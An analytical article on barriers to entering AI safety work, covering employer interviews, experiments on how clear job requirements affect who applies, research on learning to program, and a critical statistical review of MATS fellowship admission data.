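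A bad hire also does more harm in a small field. MATS Research, the organisation behind the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so a new colleague who needs constant help takes a place someone else could have had. Organisations respond by hiring people who can work independently from the first day. They put the most trust in a reference from a known researcher who has worked directly with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications.

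MATS stands to benefit from this finding because its fellowship gives people that kind of reference. But the first round of forum interviews showed much the same reliance on personal connections among a different set of employers.

Leaving a post empty also has drawbacks. Some candidates in the second round had met employers who openly said they would rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. A commenter who had worked in heavily regulated financial firms found this strange, writing that those firms accept the occasional bad hire as a normal part of business and worry more about failing to hire in time. None of the organisations seems to have published a comparison of the harm done by bad hires and by unfilled posts.

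### Whether scarce time explains the barriers

Screening applicants by familiarity with the community can be a rational way to save time, even if it looks arbitrary to those it excludes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of the 670 applicants have a background in the community and 20 of them could do the job. Of the other 570, 40 could do it. An employer with time for 20 interviews can expect to meet four capable people by choosing at random from the first group, and between one and two by choosing from the second. Interviewing only the first group is better for the employer, but it excludes two-thirds of the capable applicants.

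The saving depends on the employer knowing nothing else about the outsiders. A cheap test that most capable people pass and most others fail would make the insider's advantage much smaller. One interviewee suggested learning from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship, which assessed graduates in any subject on skills such as writing and analysing a problem, using a single national test whose results every federal agency recognised. AI safety has many separate employers and nobody to place people with them, so it couldn't copy the scheme directly, but employers with similar vacancies could at least share a test.

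Employers' lack of time poorly explains some of the other barriers. An eight-stage process over eight months uses more staff time than a short one. Fear of a bad hire might justify some of those stages, but it doesn't justify using a final interviewer who doesn't know the candidate's earlier work. One organisation's work test focused on one skill when the job description centred on another, which was a mistake. Using ordinary job titles would take almost no effort and probably bring in better applications.

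Applicants go without feedback partly because programmes don't have time to write to 650 people individually. Detailed reasons also carry a legal risk in some countries if they suggest unlawful discrimination. But some kinds of feedback are easier to give. An applicant collected rejection letters from more than 20 programmes and other organisations for *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, had seven versions of its letter for different situations, including for people who had narrowly missed a place, were overqualified or belonged on another track. MATS sent a candidate who reached its third stage long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. A few organisations sent only a few generic sentences. Almost half of the letters recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for people who have already taken its courses.

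Employers also save time by using more of applicants' time. The interviewers calculated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, 1,996 of the 2,000 hours go to unsuccessful applications. Even if nine in ten applicants made almost no effort, the remaining 50 would still spend about 200 hours. No organisation budgets for these hours, so hiring managers have little reason to reduce them.

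So employers have good reasons to be selective and to use crude filters at the first stage. Much of how they treat candidates after that looks more like inexperience in hiring, which is common in young organisations and fairly easy to fix.

### How far this applies to research posts

The employers in the first round described how they hire for operations and management, and many of the professionals in the second seem to have wanted jobs in operations, communications or policy. For technical research, signal mismatch is only part of the problem. The civil servant can do the policy job, but the employer doesn't recognize it. If she applied to run interpretability experiments and couldn't program, an employer would be right to conclude from her record that she couldn't do the job.

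Research employers can also test the main skill more directly. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety* is by someone who applied for AI safety jobs in 2022 and later ran hiring rounds for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They report accepting many candidates who looked mediocre on paper and rejecting others who looked good. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant with no machine learning experience on their résumé got a place on the autumn 2026 MATS fellowship, working with OpenAI's safety team. That is encouraging for people with unusual résumés, though someone without machine learning experience can still be a very good programmer.

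Nobody seems to have published interviews with applicants for research posts that are comparable to the forum study. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly individual accounts. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records how long each of one applicant's applications took. The MATS application took 22 hours, including 13 on separate applications to particular mentors and three on a work test, and did not lead to an offer. Some of that work could be reused, since other fellowships ask similar general questions. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, another applicant describes giving priority to job and fellowship applications for about seven months from March 2025, and concludes that entry-level posts are practically impossible for entry-level people to get. The applicant advises people with enough savings to start doing the work without waiting for a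 post.

These accounts fit what the employers told MATS Research. A shortage of supervisors affects research posts more directly than communications jobs, and a newcomer from philosophy or law is unlikely to know a researcher who could vouch for them. An academic reference is a weak substitute because, in one employer's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some organisations wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people. Others found even three months too short to tell whether a researcher could work without close supervision.

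Skills from other disciplines may also count for less among technical researchers. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026, *Studying People to Study AI*) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The respondents broadly agreed that studies with human participants are valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. A technical team might therefore give a psychologist little credit for being good at such studies. This is an inference from the attitudes of people already in the field, since Bo and colleagues didn't study hiring.

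Vague criteria can't be the only barrier to technical jobs. A METR staff member once promised an interview, with flights paid and no work history required, to anyone who did well on one of the benchmarks METR gives to AI systems. Many people had said they wanted to work at METR, but as far as the staff member could remember, nobody sent in a solution or even mentioned trying. Some may have tried, failed and been too embarrassed to say so.

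## Experiments on who applies and who learns to program

METR's unanswered offer of an interview is one anecdote, so it can't show whether people apply more readily when they know what an employer wants. Economists have tested this with experiments on job adverts, and other researchers have studied who learns to program and what teachers believe about those who struggle. None of this work was done in AI safety. The experiments on applying mostly compare women with men rather than people from different professions, and the programming studies involve beginners or ordinary university courses.

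### How a vague requirement puts people off

Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, set out a simple model of the decision to apply. Let P be a person's own estimate of her chance of getting the job. A₁ is what she gains if she applies and gets it, A₀ is what she has if she applies and fails, c is the cost of applying, and A is what she has if she doesn't apply. If she cares only about the average outcome, she applies when

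P × A₁ + (1 − P) × A₀ − c ≥ A

Her estimate of P depends on how good she thinks she is and on how good she thinks the employer needs her to be. Coffman and her co-authors call the second "the bar".

Suppose two people know they would each score 70 on a test of the relevant skill, and the employer would accept anyone above 65. The advert asks only for "strong analytical skills". One person guesses that the bar is 60 and applies, while the other guesses 80 and doesn't, although they are equally able and equally confident. Stating the bar of 65 in the advert would lead the second person to apply, but it would also deter someone who would score 62 and had guessed 60. A clear bar may therefore change who applies more than how many do. 80,000 Hours asks for a "strong quantitative background", which is just as vague.

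People seem to differ in how high they think the bar is for being qualified. In a laboratory at Harvard, about 200 people, mostly undergraduates, read real adverts for jobs in the Boston area. On a scale of 1 to 10, women rated their own qualifications 4.22 on average, and men rated theirs 4.65. Women rated the typical Harvard undergraduate's qualifications 5.68, and men rated them 6.55. Since the second question wasn't about the respondents themselves, the gap suggests that women placed the bar higher (or thought less of Harvard undergraduates). These results compare existing groups, without random assignment.

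### What happened when employers named a score

Coffman and her co-authors then ran experiments in which randomly chosen participants saw a clear requirement. The experiment with the least encouraging results recruited 1,502 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers took a short test of science, mathematics and mechanical reasoning. Before a second round, each could accept a sure $2 or give it up to apply for a promotion, which paid a bonus and an extra 20 cents for each correct answer. A random half of the workers read that most employers wanted a score above 10.

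Without that information, men put their chance of promotion at 48% on average and women at 39%. Among people with the same score, the gap was still about 7 percentage points. In the model, a worker who expects eight correct answers and is offered a $3 bonus would gain $4.60 from the promotion but give up $2 by applying, so applying is worthwhile if P is above 2 / 4.60, or about 43%. The gap could therefore affect who applies, since the average man's estimate is above 43% and the average woman's is below it.

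Men and women did not differ significantly in how large a bonus they needed before they would apply, although more women than men refused to apply at any bonus offered (22% against 16%). Naming the score removed the gender gap in beliefs among qualified workers but had no clear effect on applications. One possible reason is that many workers disliked letting someone else's decision affect their pay. More than a quarter said they would never choose to do so.

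The results were different on Upwork, a freelancing site. The researchers posed as an employer and invited 1,083 freelancers, who didn't know this was an experiment, to apply for one of two short writing jobs, an ordinary one at $70 and an "expert" one at $150. Everyone read a general request for management or analytical ability, "as demonstrated through education, past work experience, and test scores". A random third read nothing more, another third also read the score that most successful applicants would have, and the rest read an invitation for people with that score to apply for the expert job.

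Among the 256 freelancers who had the required score, 6% of women applied for the expert job after reading the general request alone and 29% after reading the invitation. Men applied at about the same rate, 19% to 23%, whichever version they saw. Just describing successful applicants had a smaller effect on women, and that effect could have been due to chance.

The rise from 6% to 29% is striking, but it is a difference between about two women and about ten. Only about 100 of the qualified freelancers were women, or roughly 33 for each version. The researchers also registered the experiment only after finishing it, so readers can't check the analysis against an earlier plan.

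A larger follow-up deals with both weaknesses. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Whether to Apply* (2021), the researchers specified their main outcome and planned sample before they began. They ended with 2,243 participants from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and at least 142 people in every combination of wording, gender and qualification. The World Economic Forum's *Why clear job descriptions matter for gender equality* (2024) reports that 42% of qualified women and 56% of qualified men applied for the advanced job when the wording was vague. With a stated score, up to 62% of qualified women applied, and qualified men also became more likely to apply.

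*Whether to Apply* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2024) provides fairly good evidence that a clear bar for applying leads more qualified women to apply. It raised their applications on two of the three sites, and the better-designed of those two experiments had the smaller effect, about 20 points. The published version reports mixed effects on men across all the experiments.

### A larger trial with a different pattern

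People often repeat the claim that men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the requirements and women only when they meet 100%. Salwender and Stahlberg (2024) point out in *Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified* that this claim comes from a speculative comment, not from data. Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, an online experiment with 10,468 people who had recently looked for work or expected to look soon. Each participant saw one of three versions of an invented advert and said how likely they would be to apply.

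Men were willing to apply when they met 52.1% of the requirements and women when they met 55.7%. This gap appeared only among less qualified people, whereas on Upwork and Prolific it appeared among qualified people. The studies measured qualification differently, one by people's reports of their experience and the other by test scores, and saying you would apply for an imaginary job has no consequences. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that the people who hold back are always talented outsiders.

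Nicks and colleagues also wanted to test whether clear wording helps. One version of the advert asked for "good leadership skills", and another asked for people who had managed at least two others or led a group towards a goal. Participants didn't find the longer version any less ambiguous, so the trial couldn't test the idea. A job description that lists experiences in detail may still leave readers unsure how much is enough, whereas a required test score makes this clear.

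Employers can also change who applies in other ways. Coffman and colleagues describe a trial by Abraham and Stein in which removing optional requirements and softening the rest brought in more applicants. They also cite an experiment by Del Carpio and Guadalupe in which women were more likely to choose a technology training programme after seeing another woman's success story. Success stories like Askell's may therefore encourage philosophers to apply, whether or not her success was typical.

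Encouragement can also matter after a rejection. Bohnet, Chai and colleagues randomly assigned different messages to 1,386 people whom an organisation had just turned down in the final round for a senior role. Women who received confidence-boosting information and a statement of the organisation's commitment to gender diversity were 10.9 percentage points more likely to apply again. Confidence-boosting information alone also closed the gap between women and men, but it did so by changing how many men reapplied. A large AI safety fellowship could run the same kind of trial on its rejected applicants almost for free.

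### From gender to academic background

In the model, anyone who overestimates the requirements will stay away, not only women. A lawyer who has never met an alignment researcher has much less to base an estimate on than a computer science student whose friends have been through a fellowship. Vague requirements therefore plausibly discourage people from other fields more than they discourage insiders. But lawyers could also underestimate the requirements, and these experiments didn't compare people by academic background.

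The experiments compared men and women with similar scores. Lawyers and engineers usually don't have similar scores on a coding test, so even if everyone knew the requirements, many lawyers would rightly decide not to apply. On Upwork, the invitation made unqualified women about 9 percentage points less likely to apply for the expert job, and total applications for that job fell slightly. Clear requirements would save unsuitable applicants a lot of time, but they might not bring more people into technical work from other fields.

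They would also help less where most qualified applicants are rejected. At a very selective fellowship, someone who learns that she meets the minimum may still correctly put P, her chance of success, at 5% and decide that the application isn't worth the time.

A course with open enrolment is a better place to try clearer wording. BlueDot could show visitors one of two descriptions at random, one calling the course "for technical people" and the other stating that the two-hour introduction is enough preparation, and then count applications by academic background. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 50%, it would need about 600 suitable people for each version. BlueDot seems large enough to do this.

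### Fields that prize brilliance

People may also avoid a field because they think it needs a kind of mind they don't have. Princeton University's *Women seen as lacking natural 'brilliance' may explain underrepresentation in academia* (2015) describes a survey by Leslie and colleagues, published in *Science* that year, which asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines how much success in their own subject depended on raw talent. Disciplines that put more weight on brilliance tended to award a smaller share of their doctorates to women. This is a correlation across only 30 data points, one per discipline, and the disciplines differ in many other ways.

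Ginther and Kahn's *Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"* added detailed scores from the test that many US graduate schools require. It concluded that a subject's mathematical content was associated with its share of women and that beliefs about talent were irrelevant. Cimpian and Leslie's *Response to Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"* objected that the added variables overlapped too much. When several test scores rise and fall together across disciplines, a regression can't reliably separate their effects, and another variable that moves with them may wrongly appear irrelevant. The response put the overlap at more than 100 times the recommended limit and reported that beliefs still predicted gender gaps in analyses that avoided it. This is a serious objection to the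 critique, but a correlation across disciplines still doesn't show that beliefs cause the gaps.

Later experiments by Bian and colleagues provide better evidence of causation because they randomly assigned the message each participant read. Women were less interested in an opportunity, relative to men, when its description stressed brilliance than when it stressed hard work. The experiments measured interest rather than career outcomes, and they again compared women with men.

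This explanation doesn't fit philosophers very well. Philosophy was among the disciplines whose members put the most weight on brilliance, so a philosophy graduate considering technical AI safety already comes from a field that values it highly. If she hesitates, it is more likely because she thinks she lacks a particular talent, for mathematics or programming.

### Whether people either can or can't program

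Many computing teachers think of programming as a talent that students either have or lack. *Evidence That Computer Science Grades Are Not Bimodal*, by Patitsas, Berlin and colleagues, cites an earlier survey in which 77% of computing faculty strongly disagreed that nearly everyone can succeed in the subject with enough work. Teachers who see programming as a talent often say that their grades form two humps, one for each kind of student. The paper "The Camel Has Two Humps" helped make the idea famous. According to Communications of the ACM, it was never peer reviewed, several attempts to replicate it failed, and it was eventually retracted.

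To see whether the humps exist, Patitsas and her co-authors collected 30,214 final grades from 778 computing classes at the University of British Columbia between 1996 and 2013. They set aside 455 classes whose grades had a kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values, of 3 or more, because they reasoned that such grades couldn't have two peaks. Of the other 323 classes, 45 passed a statistical test for more than one peak, which is 5.8% of all the classes.

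The rule for setting classes aside doesn't work when one group is much smaller than the other. If nine in ten students average 75 and the rest average 20, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group, the grades have two obvious peaks but a kurtosis of about 6.4, so the researchers would have counted the class as having one peak. Their result is good evidence against two peaks of similar size, but weaker evidence against a small group of students who understand almost nothing.

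Final grades may also miss students who gave up. Doucette's *High failure rates in introductory computer science courses* looked at four offerings of one course. The grades had two humps in all four when students who withdrew were counted as failures, but in only one offering of the non-remedial course when those students were left out. By contrast, *Exploring Bimodality in Introductory Computer Science Performance Distributions*, by Basnet, Payne and colleagues, found no sign of two humps in three introductory courses at a university in the south-western United States.

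Patitsas and colleagues also ran an experiment to see why teachers believe in the humps. They showed 53 computing teachers six charts, each of 100 invented grades that a computer had drawn from a single bell curve. With so few grades, three of the charts had several peaks by chance. A random half of the teachers first answered a question that mentioned the common belief in two-humped grades, and they were more likely to see two humps in the charts. Some may have taken the researchers' word for it. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper doesn't give the two groups' averages.

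Teachers who believed in innate talent also saw more humps, but this is only a correlation because nobody assigned their beliefs. Still, a career changer who struggles in a first programming class has reason to be wary of a teacher who says that some people lack the talent, since the teacher may be seeing a pattern in noise.

People could still differ widely in how well they learn to program without forming two distinct groups. Adult height varies this way, with a few people easily able to reach a top shelf that others never will.

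### Language, reasoning and numbers as predictors

In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues recruited 42 adults aged 18 to 35 who had never programmed and gave them ten 45-minute sessions of an online Python course. Five didn't finish, and the researchers excluded one more whose pace was extreme, which left 36.

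Before the lessons, participants took tests of reasoning, working memory, numeracy and language aptitude, and the researchers recorded their brain activity at rest. The language test measures how readily an English speaker would learn a foreign language. After the lessons, participants had 30 minutes to program a game of rock-paper-scissors without help. The researchers then compared how well each measure predicted the results. The best game scored 92% and the worst 1%, and the fastest learner went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest.

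The table gives the share of the differences between learners that each kind of measure accounted for.

| Outcome | Reasoning and working memory | Language aptitude | Brain activity at rest | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed through the lessons | 13% | 43% | 10% | 6% |
| Quality of the game | 58% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice test on Python | 31% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 10% | 2% |

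The method exaggerates how much more important language is than numeracy. The averages suggest a more than eightfold difference, which would be encouraging for humanities graduates. But Prat and her co-authors used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps each only if it improves on those already included. If people who reason well also tend to be good with numbers, the regression attributes the predictive power those two measures share to whichever it adds first.

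Taken alone, numeracy and language aptitude each had a correlation of 0.54 with the quality of the game, which means each explained 29% of the variance (0.54 squared). The 2% means that numeracy added little to what the researchers could already predict from the other measures, not that it hardly matters for beginners.

The sample is also very small for this kind of analysis. Only 31 people had numeracy scores, so the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.54 runs from about 0.23 to 0.75. Choosing the best of six to eight predictors with so few people usually makes the chosen ones look stronger than they would in a new group. The brain measures deserve particular caution because their correlations with learning were not significant after a standard correction for testing many at once. Prat and colleagues cite other studies that also found verbal ability helped predict success in programming,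 but those are at least 30 years old and involved other programming languages.

The evidence is strongest for reasoning, because scores on the reasoning test predicted the quality of the game better than scores on any other test, with a correlation of 0.71. Philosophy and law also reward careful reasoning, but the test used puzzles about abstract shapes, and the researchers didn't compare people by degree. A history graduate therefore can't tell from her degree whether she would do well.

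She could find out by taking the seven and a half hours of Python lessons, and would probably learn more from them than from years of thinking about what sort of brain she has. Speed through the course correlated at 0.79 with the quality of the game, more strongly than any of the aptitude tests did.

Good progress would suggest that she could learn to write something like the script in the opinion test, even without an AI assistant. It would be much weaker evidence that she could do research. The participants followed set lessons to build a game with well-known rules, while a researcher has to decide what to build and work out whether a surprising number is a discovery or a bug. Neither the lessons nor the numeracy test covered the linear algebra needed for interpretability.

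## Admission records from fellowships and what they predict

Research fellowships have to predict who will be good at research before they have seen most applicants do any, and their records can show how accurate those predictions are. MATS has published an unusually detailed analysis of its records. In 31 short studies, MATS (2026) compared applications from five cohorts with mentors' selections, mentors' later ratings of the fellows, and the fellows' publications.

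The analysis is unsigned, is not on MATS's own website, and shows no sign of peer review. Someone at MATS probably produced it for internal use, because it relies on private application data and one of its studies is titled *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* An AI coding agent seems to have done much of the work. The method notes in *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's agent Claude Code.

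That may be why the written conclusions don't always match the tables, which are the better guide when the two disagree. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that a growing share of applicants have only a bachelor's degree, but in the table that share falls from 44% in the sixth cohort to 35% in the tenth. It also reports a modest fall in doctorates, but the table shows them rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then dropping to 8% in the tenth. The percentages for the tenth cohort add up to only 75, and many of the missing quarter probably have doctorates.

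### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The tenth cohort was the first for which MATS reviewed all applications centrally instead of having mentors review their own applicants. It was also the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then graded the rest against a rubric, and MATS combined the grades into a single score to decide who advanced. At the last stage, people applied to particular mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS made offers to those ranked highest and put the others on a waiting list. In the table, based on MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, "shortlisted" means at least one mentor ranked the person.

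| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Shortlisted | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Elsewhere the analysis puts the last stage at about 600 people, which seems to cover only the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI models. For that track, MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the central score, which runs from 0 to 4:

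score = 0.50 × research × relevance + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering makes up 50% of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly related to the chosen mentors' work, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

An invented applicant with a grade of 3 for everything and directly relevant experience scores 1.50 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 3.0. If her experience is distant, her research counts as 1.8 instead of 3, so she scores 0.90 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 2.4. That lowers her score by 0.6, about as much as a technical grade 1.7 points lower would. If her technical grade is also only 1, as it might be for a historian who has just learned Python, she scores 0.90 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.7.

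MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average score of 2.46 for applicants who reached the last stage and 1.78 for those MATS rejected just before it. The historian with good technical grades would therefore be close to the average finalist, and the one who had just learned Python would be slightly below the average for the rejected group. Applicants could still advance with scores far below these averages. The 14 lowest scorers among those MATS advanced in the ordinary way averaged 0.06, but they had probably also applied to another track and got through on its score.

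### Predicting whom mentors choose

MATS mostly measures prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Suppose two successful applicants scored 3.1 and 2.2, and three unsuccessful ones scored 2.6, 1.9 and 1.4. The successful applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

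Among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, the central score predicted which ones mentors shortlisted, with an AUC of 0.82. Much of that accuracy is circular, because MATS used the score to decide which applicants the mentors would see. If MATS had given every applicant a random number and rejected the lower half, that number would have had an AUC of about 0.77.

Among people who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.68. This is a fairer test, but it errs in the opposite direction because of range restriction, the weakening of a relationship when only people already selected for high scores are observed. Most weak applicants were gone by then, and it is harder to tell a good applicant from a slightly better one than from a bad one. The score's true AUC among all applicants is probably between the two figures.

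According to the table, 16% to 31% of applicants in each of the bottom three fifths by score reached the last stage, although MATS concludes that they "essentially never" do. But mentors shortlisted only about 2% of these applicants, compared with 29% of the top fifth.

MATS chose the weights in the formula by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would best have predicted the mentors' choices. They were 0.57 for research, 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software engineering, 0.05 for soft skills and zero for machine learning engineering. But only 65 of the 480 people in this calculation made a shortlist, and the new weights raised the AUC from just 0.67 to 0.71. Giving all five grades equal weight did about as well as MATS's own formula. An applicant would be rash to neglect machine learning engineering because of these numbers.

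MATS also tried other values for the relevance multiplier, and none improved the AUC by more than 0.01. So mentors seem to prefer people whose experience is close to their own work, by roughly as much as MATS assumes. MATS didn't test whether fellows with less relevant experience do worse during the fellowship, which matters more to someone coming from history or law.

### A coding test that predicts admission but not performance

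For several years, MATS has given applicants a coding test from CodeSignal. After its winter 2023–24 programme, it planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test scores with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings of the fellows.

The second comparison uses a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), with 0 meaning no relationship. Put n people in order on each measure, let d be the difference between a person's two positions, and add up the squares of d. If nobody ties, the rank correlation is

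ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five fellows ranked 1st to 5th in the coding test, and 5th, 2nd, 1st, 3rd and 4th respectively in their mentors' ratings. The squared differences are 16, 0, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22, so the rank correlation ρ is 1 − (6 × 22)/(5 × 24), or −0.1. The correlation in the real results was about as weak.

| Cohort | Applicants with scores | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Rank correlation with ratings |
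|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Weighting the three cohorts by size gives an average correlation between scores and mentor ratings of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.24 to +0.06. High scorers were much more likely to get in, but mentors rated them no better than the others who were admitted.

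Two smaller comparisons add little. In one, MATS let 14 people into the last stage because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Mentors shortlisted five of them and none of the 14 lowest scorers whom MATS had advanced normally, and MATS concluded that the coding scores had added clear value. But the 14 good coders averaged 2.55 on the central score, above the average for the whole stage, so the two groups weren't comparable.

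In the other comparison, 87 applicants finished a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI use to choose fellows for their joint project. MATS reports that the results had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the coding test and 0.05 with the central score. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The applicants had already passed several rounds of selection.

The analysis recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight, though the autumn 2026 application still has one.

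### Why coding skill could still matter

A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* explained the difficulty with an example from basketball. Teams aren't wrong to choose tall players, even though height has little to do with pay among professionals. The link is weak because nearly everyone in the league is already tall, and the shorter players got there by being exceptional at something else.

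Suppose research performance is the sum of coding skill and judgement, each marked out of ten. A fellowship admits people whose total is at least 12, but those with totals above 13 take jobs at AI companies instead, so all the fellows have totals between 12 and 13. A fellow with 9 for coding and 3 for judgement performs as well as one with 4 and 8. Mentors would be able to predict almost nothing about fellows' performance from their coding scores, even though coding counts as much as judgement.

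MATS's data contain a hint of this trade-off. Mentors also rated fellows on "mission alignment", or how far they shared the fellowship's aims. This rating's correlation with the coding score was −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. All three are negative, although MATS calls the correlations with individual ratings "small and inconsistent across cohorts". One would expect negative correlations if some people got in because they could code and others because they cared about AI safety.

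Range restriction without any trade-off probably isn't enough to explain the results. If the correlation were 0.30 among all applicants, and fellows' scores were half as spread out as applicants', the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.16 among fellows. That is above the interval for the three cohorts combined. So either there is a trade-off, or coding skill beyond a certain minimum adds little to how mentors rate a fellow.

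Neither possibility implies that someone who can't program would do well. MATS rarely admits such people to its experimental projects, so its records contain almost no evidence about them. The coding results are relevant to someone who programs adequately and worries about being slower than the engineers. A fellowship could learn more by admitting a few randomly chosen people with low coding scores, though mentors would have to agree to supervise them.

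The Yale study had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Yale's effective altruism group ran a discussion fellowship and compared applicants' interview scores with how involved they later were in the group. It interviewed between 22 and 40 people each time, for about 15 places. The organisers accepted that range restriction could explain the weak result in the terms with the most applicants. They thought this less likely in the spring terms, when they admitted most interviewees.

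A similar group at the London School of Economics found that its scores predicted fellows' overall performance, though not very well. The total score had no simple correlation with later involvement, but it did correlate with the quality of fellows' contributions to discussion. Higher marks for writing were associated with less involvement. A reader commenting on *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted* suggested that the measures might be capturing something other than what the organisers intended. Neither group was choosing researchers, and turning up to a student society is very different from doing good experiments. But both found, as MATS did, that a score can seem sensible to the people who use it and still predict little among those they admit.

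### How much an application can predict

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measures how much of the variation in fellows' ratings the coding score explains when combined with other information, such as education and reviewers' grades. The combination explained 8% of the variation among 57 fellows in the seventh cohort, 34% among 67 in the eighth and 26% among 55 in the ninth. The accompanying text gives the result as under 25%, which is wrong for the eighth and ninth cohorts.

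These percentages are also too high because the groups were small. With k pieces of information about n people, random numbers would explain k/(n − 1) of the variation on average. MATS seems to have used five pieces of information for the seventh cohort and nine for the others, so chance alone would give about 9%, 14% and 17%. The usual adjustment reduces the three results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. "Under 25%" is therefore about right, although the analysis itself doesn't justify it.

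Human reviewers may supply most of the information that predicts mentor ratings. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares reviewers' grades for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation with a language model's counts of the skills on each résumé. The human grades explained 16% of the variation in mentor ratings in one cohort and 18% in the other. The automated counts explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than random numbers would. MATS acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the 2026 system, which also turns the evidence about skills into full grades, because it hadn't regraded the older applications that way. In May 2026 there were no mentor ratings for the tenth cohort, so MATS was choosing fellows with a score that it had never compared with how fellows perform.

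Mentors' ratings of fellows are a poor outcome to predict. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* A mentor who likes a fellow's work apparently tends to give higher marks in all four areas. Mentors also chose these fellows, so they are partly grading their own decisions.

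Mentor ratings agree only weakly with other measures of the same fellows. During the programme, each fellow writes a research plan, which reviewers score. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations between plan scores and mentor ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The plan scores also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published. Since mentors who have watched a fellow work and reviewers who have read a detailed plan agree so little on who is good, there is little reason to expect an application form to do much better. MATS adds that a fellow's project and how well they get on with their mentor also affect the mentor's rating, and neither is known when fellows apply.

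Publication looks easier to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts for whether a fellow went on to publish. But MATS tested each formula on the same people it had used to fit it, and one cohort had only 21 people, ten of whom had published. A formula with several features can separate ten people from eleven fairly well by luck. Fellows from the ninth cohort had also had only about six months to publish. The most useful single feature in the two latest cohorts was the reviewers' grade for earlier publications, so people who had published before tended to publish again.

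### Applicants from other fields

None of the tables separates people with non-technical training from everyone else. The records include the level of applicants' degrees but no results by subject, so we can't tell how many philosophers or lawyers applied, got in or did well. In *Policy and Governance*, MATS says it accepts people from many backgrounds, including policy, economics, cognitive science and public health, and asks for strong motivation plus evidence of technical aptitude, research potential or relevant operational experience. That wording is encouraging because it suggests that applicants need only one of the three kinds of evidence. But the central score for the empirical track adds these qualities together, so a low technical grade lowers an applicant's total substantially.

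The type of referee each applicant named is the closest thing to a comparison by field. The table below uses figures from MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* for applicants to all tracks.

| Applicants with a referee from | Number | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| An AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% |
| Government or a policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% |
| University AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% |
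| University social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% |
| Industry outside AI | 296 | 4.4% |
| Anywhere (at least one referee) | 1,791 | 10.4% |

Applicants with a referee from the humanities, social science or policy did about as well as the average applicant with any referee. Applicants with government referees did slightly better according to the table, but worse according to the text. Only applicants with referees from other industries did clearly worse.

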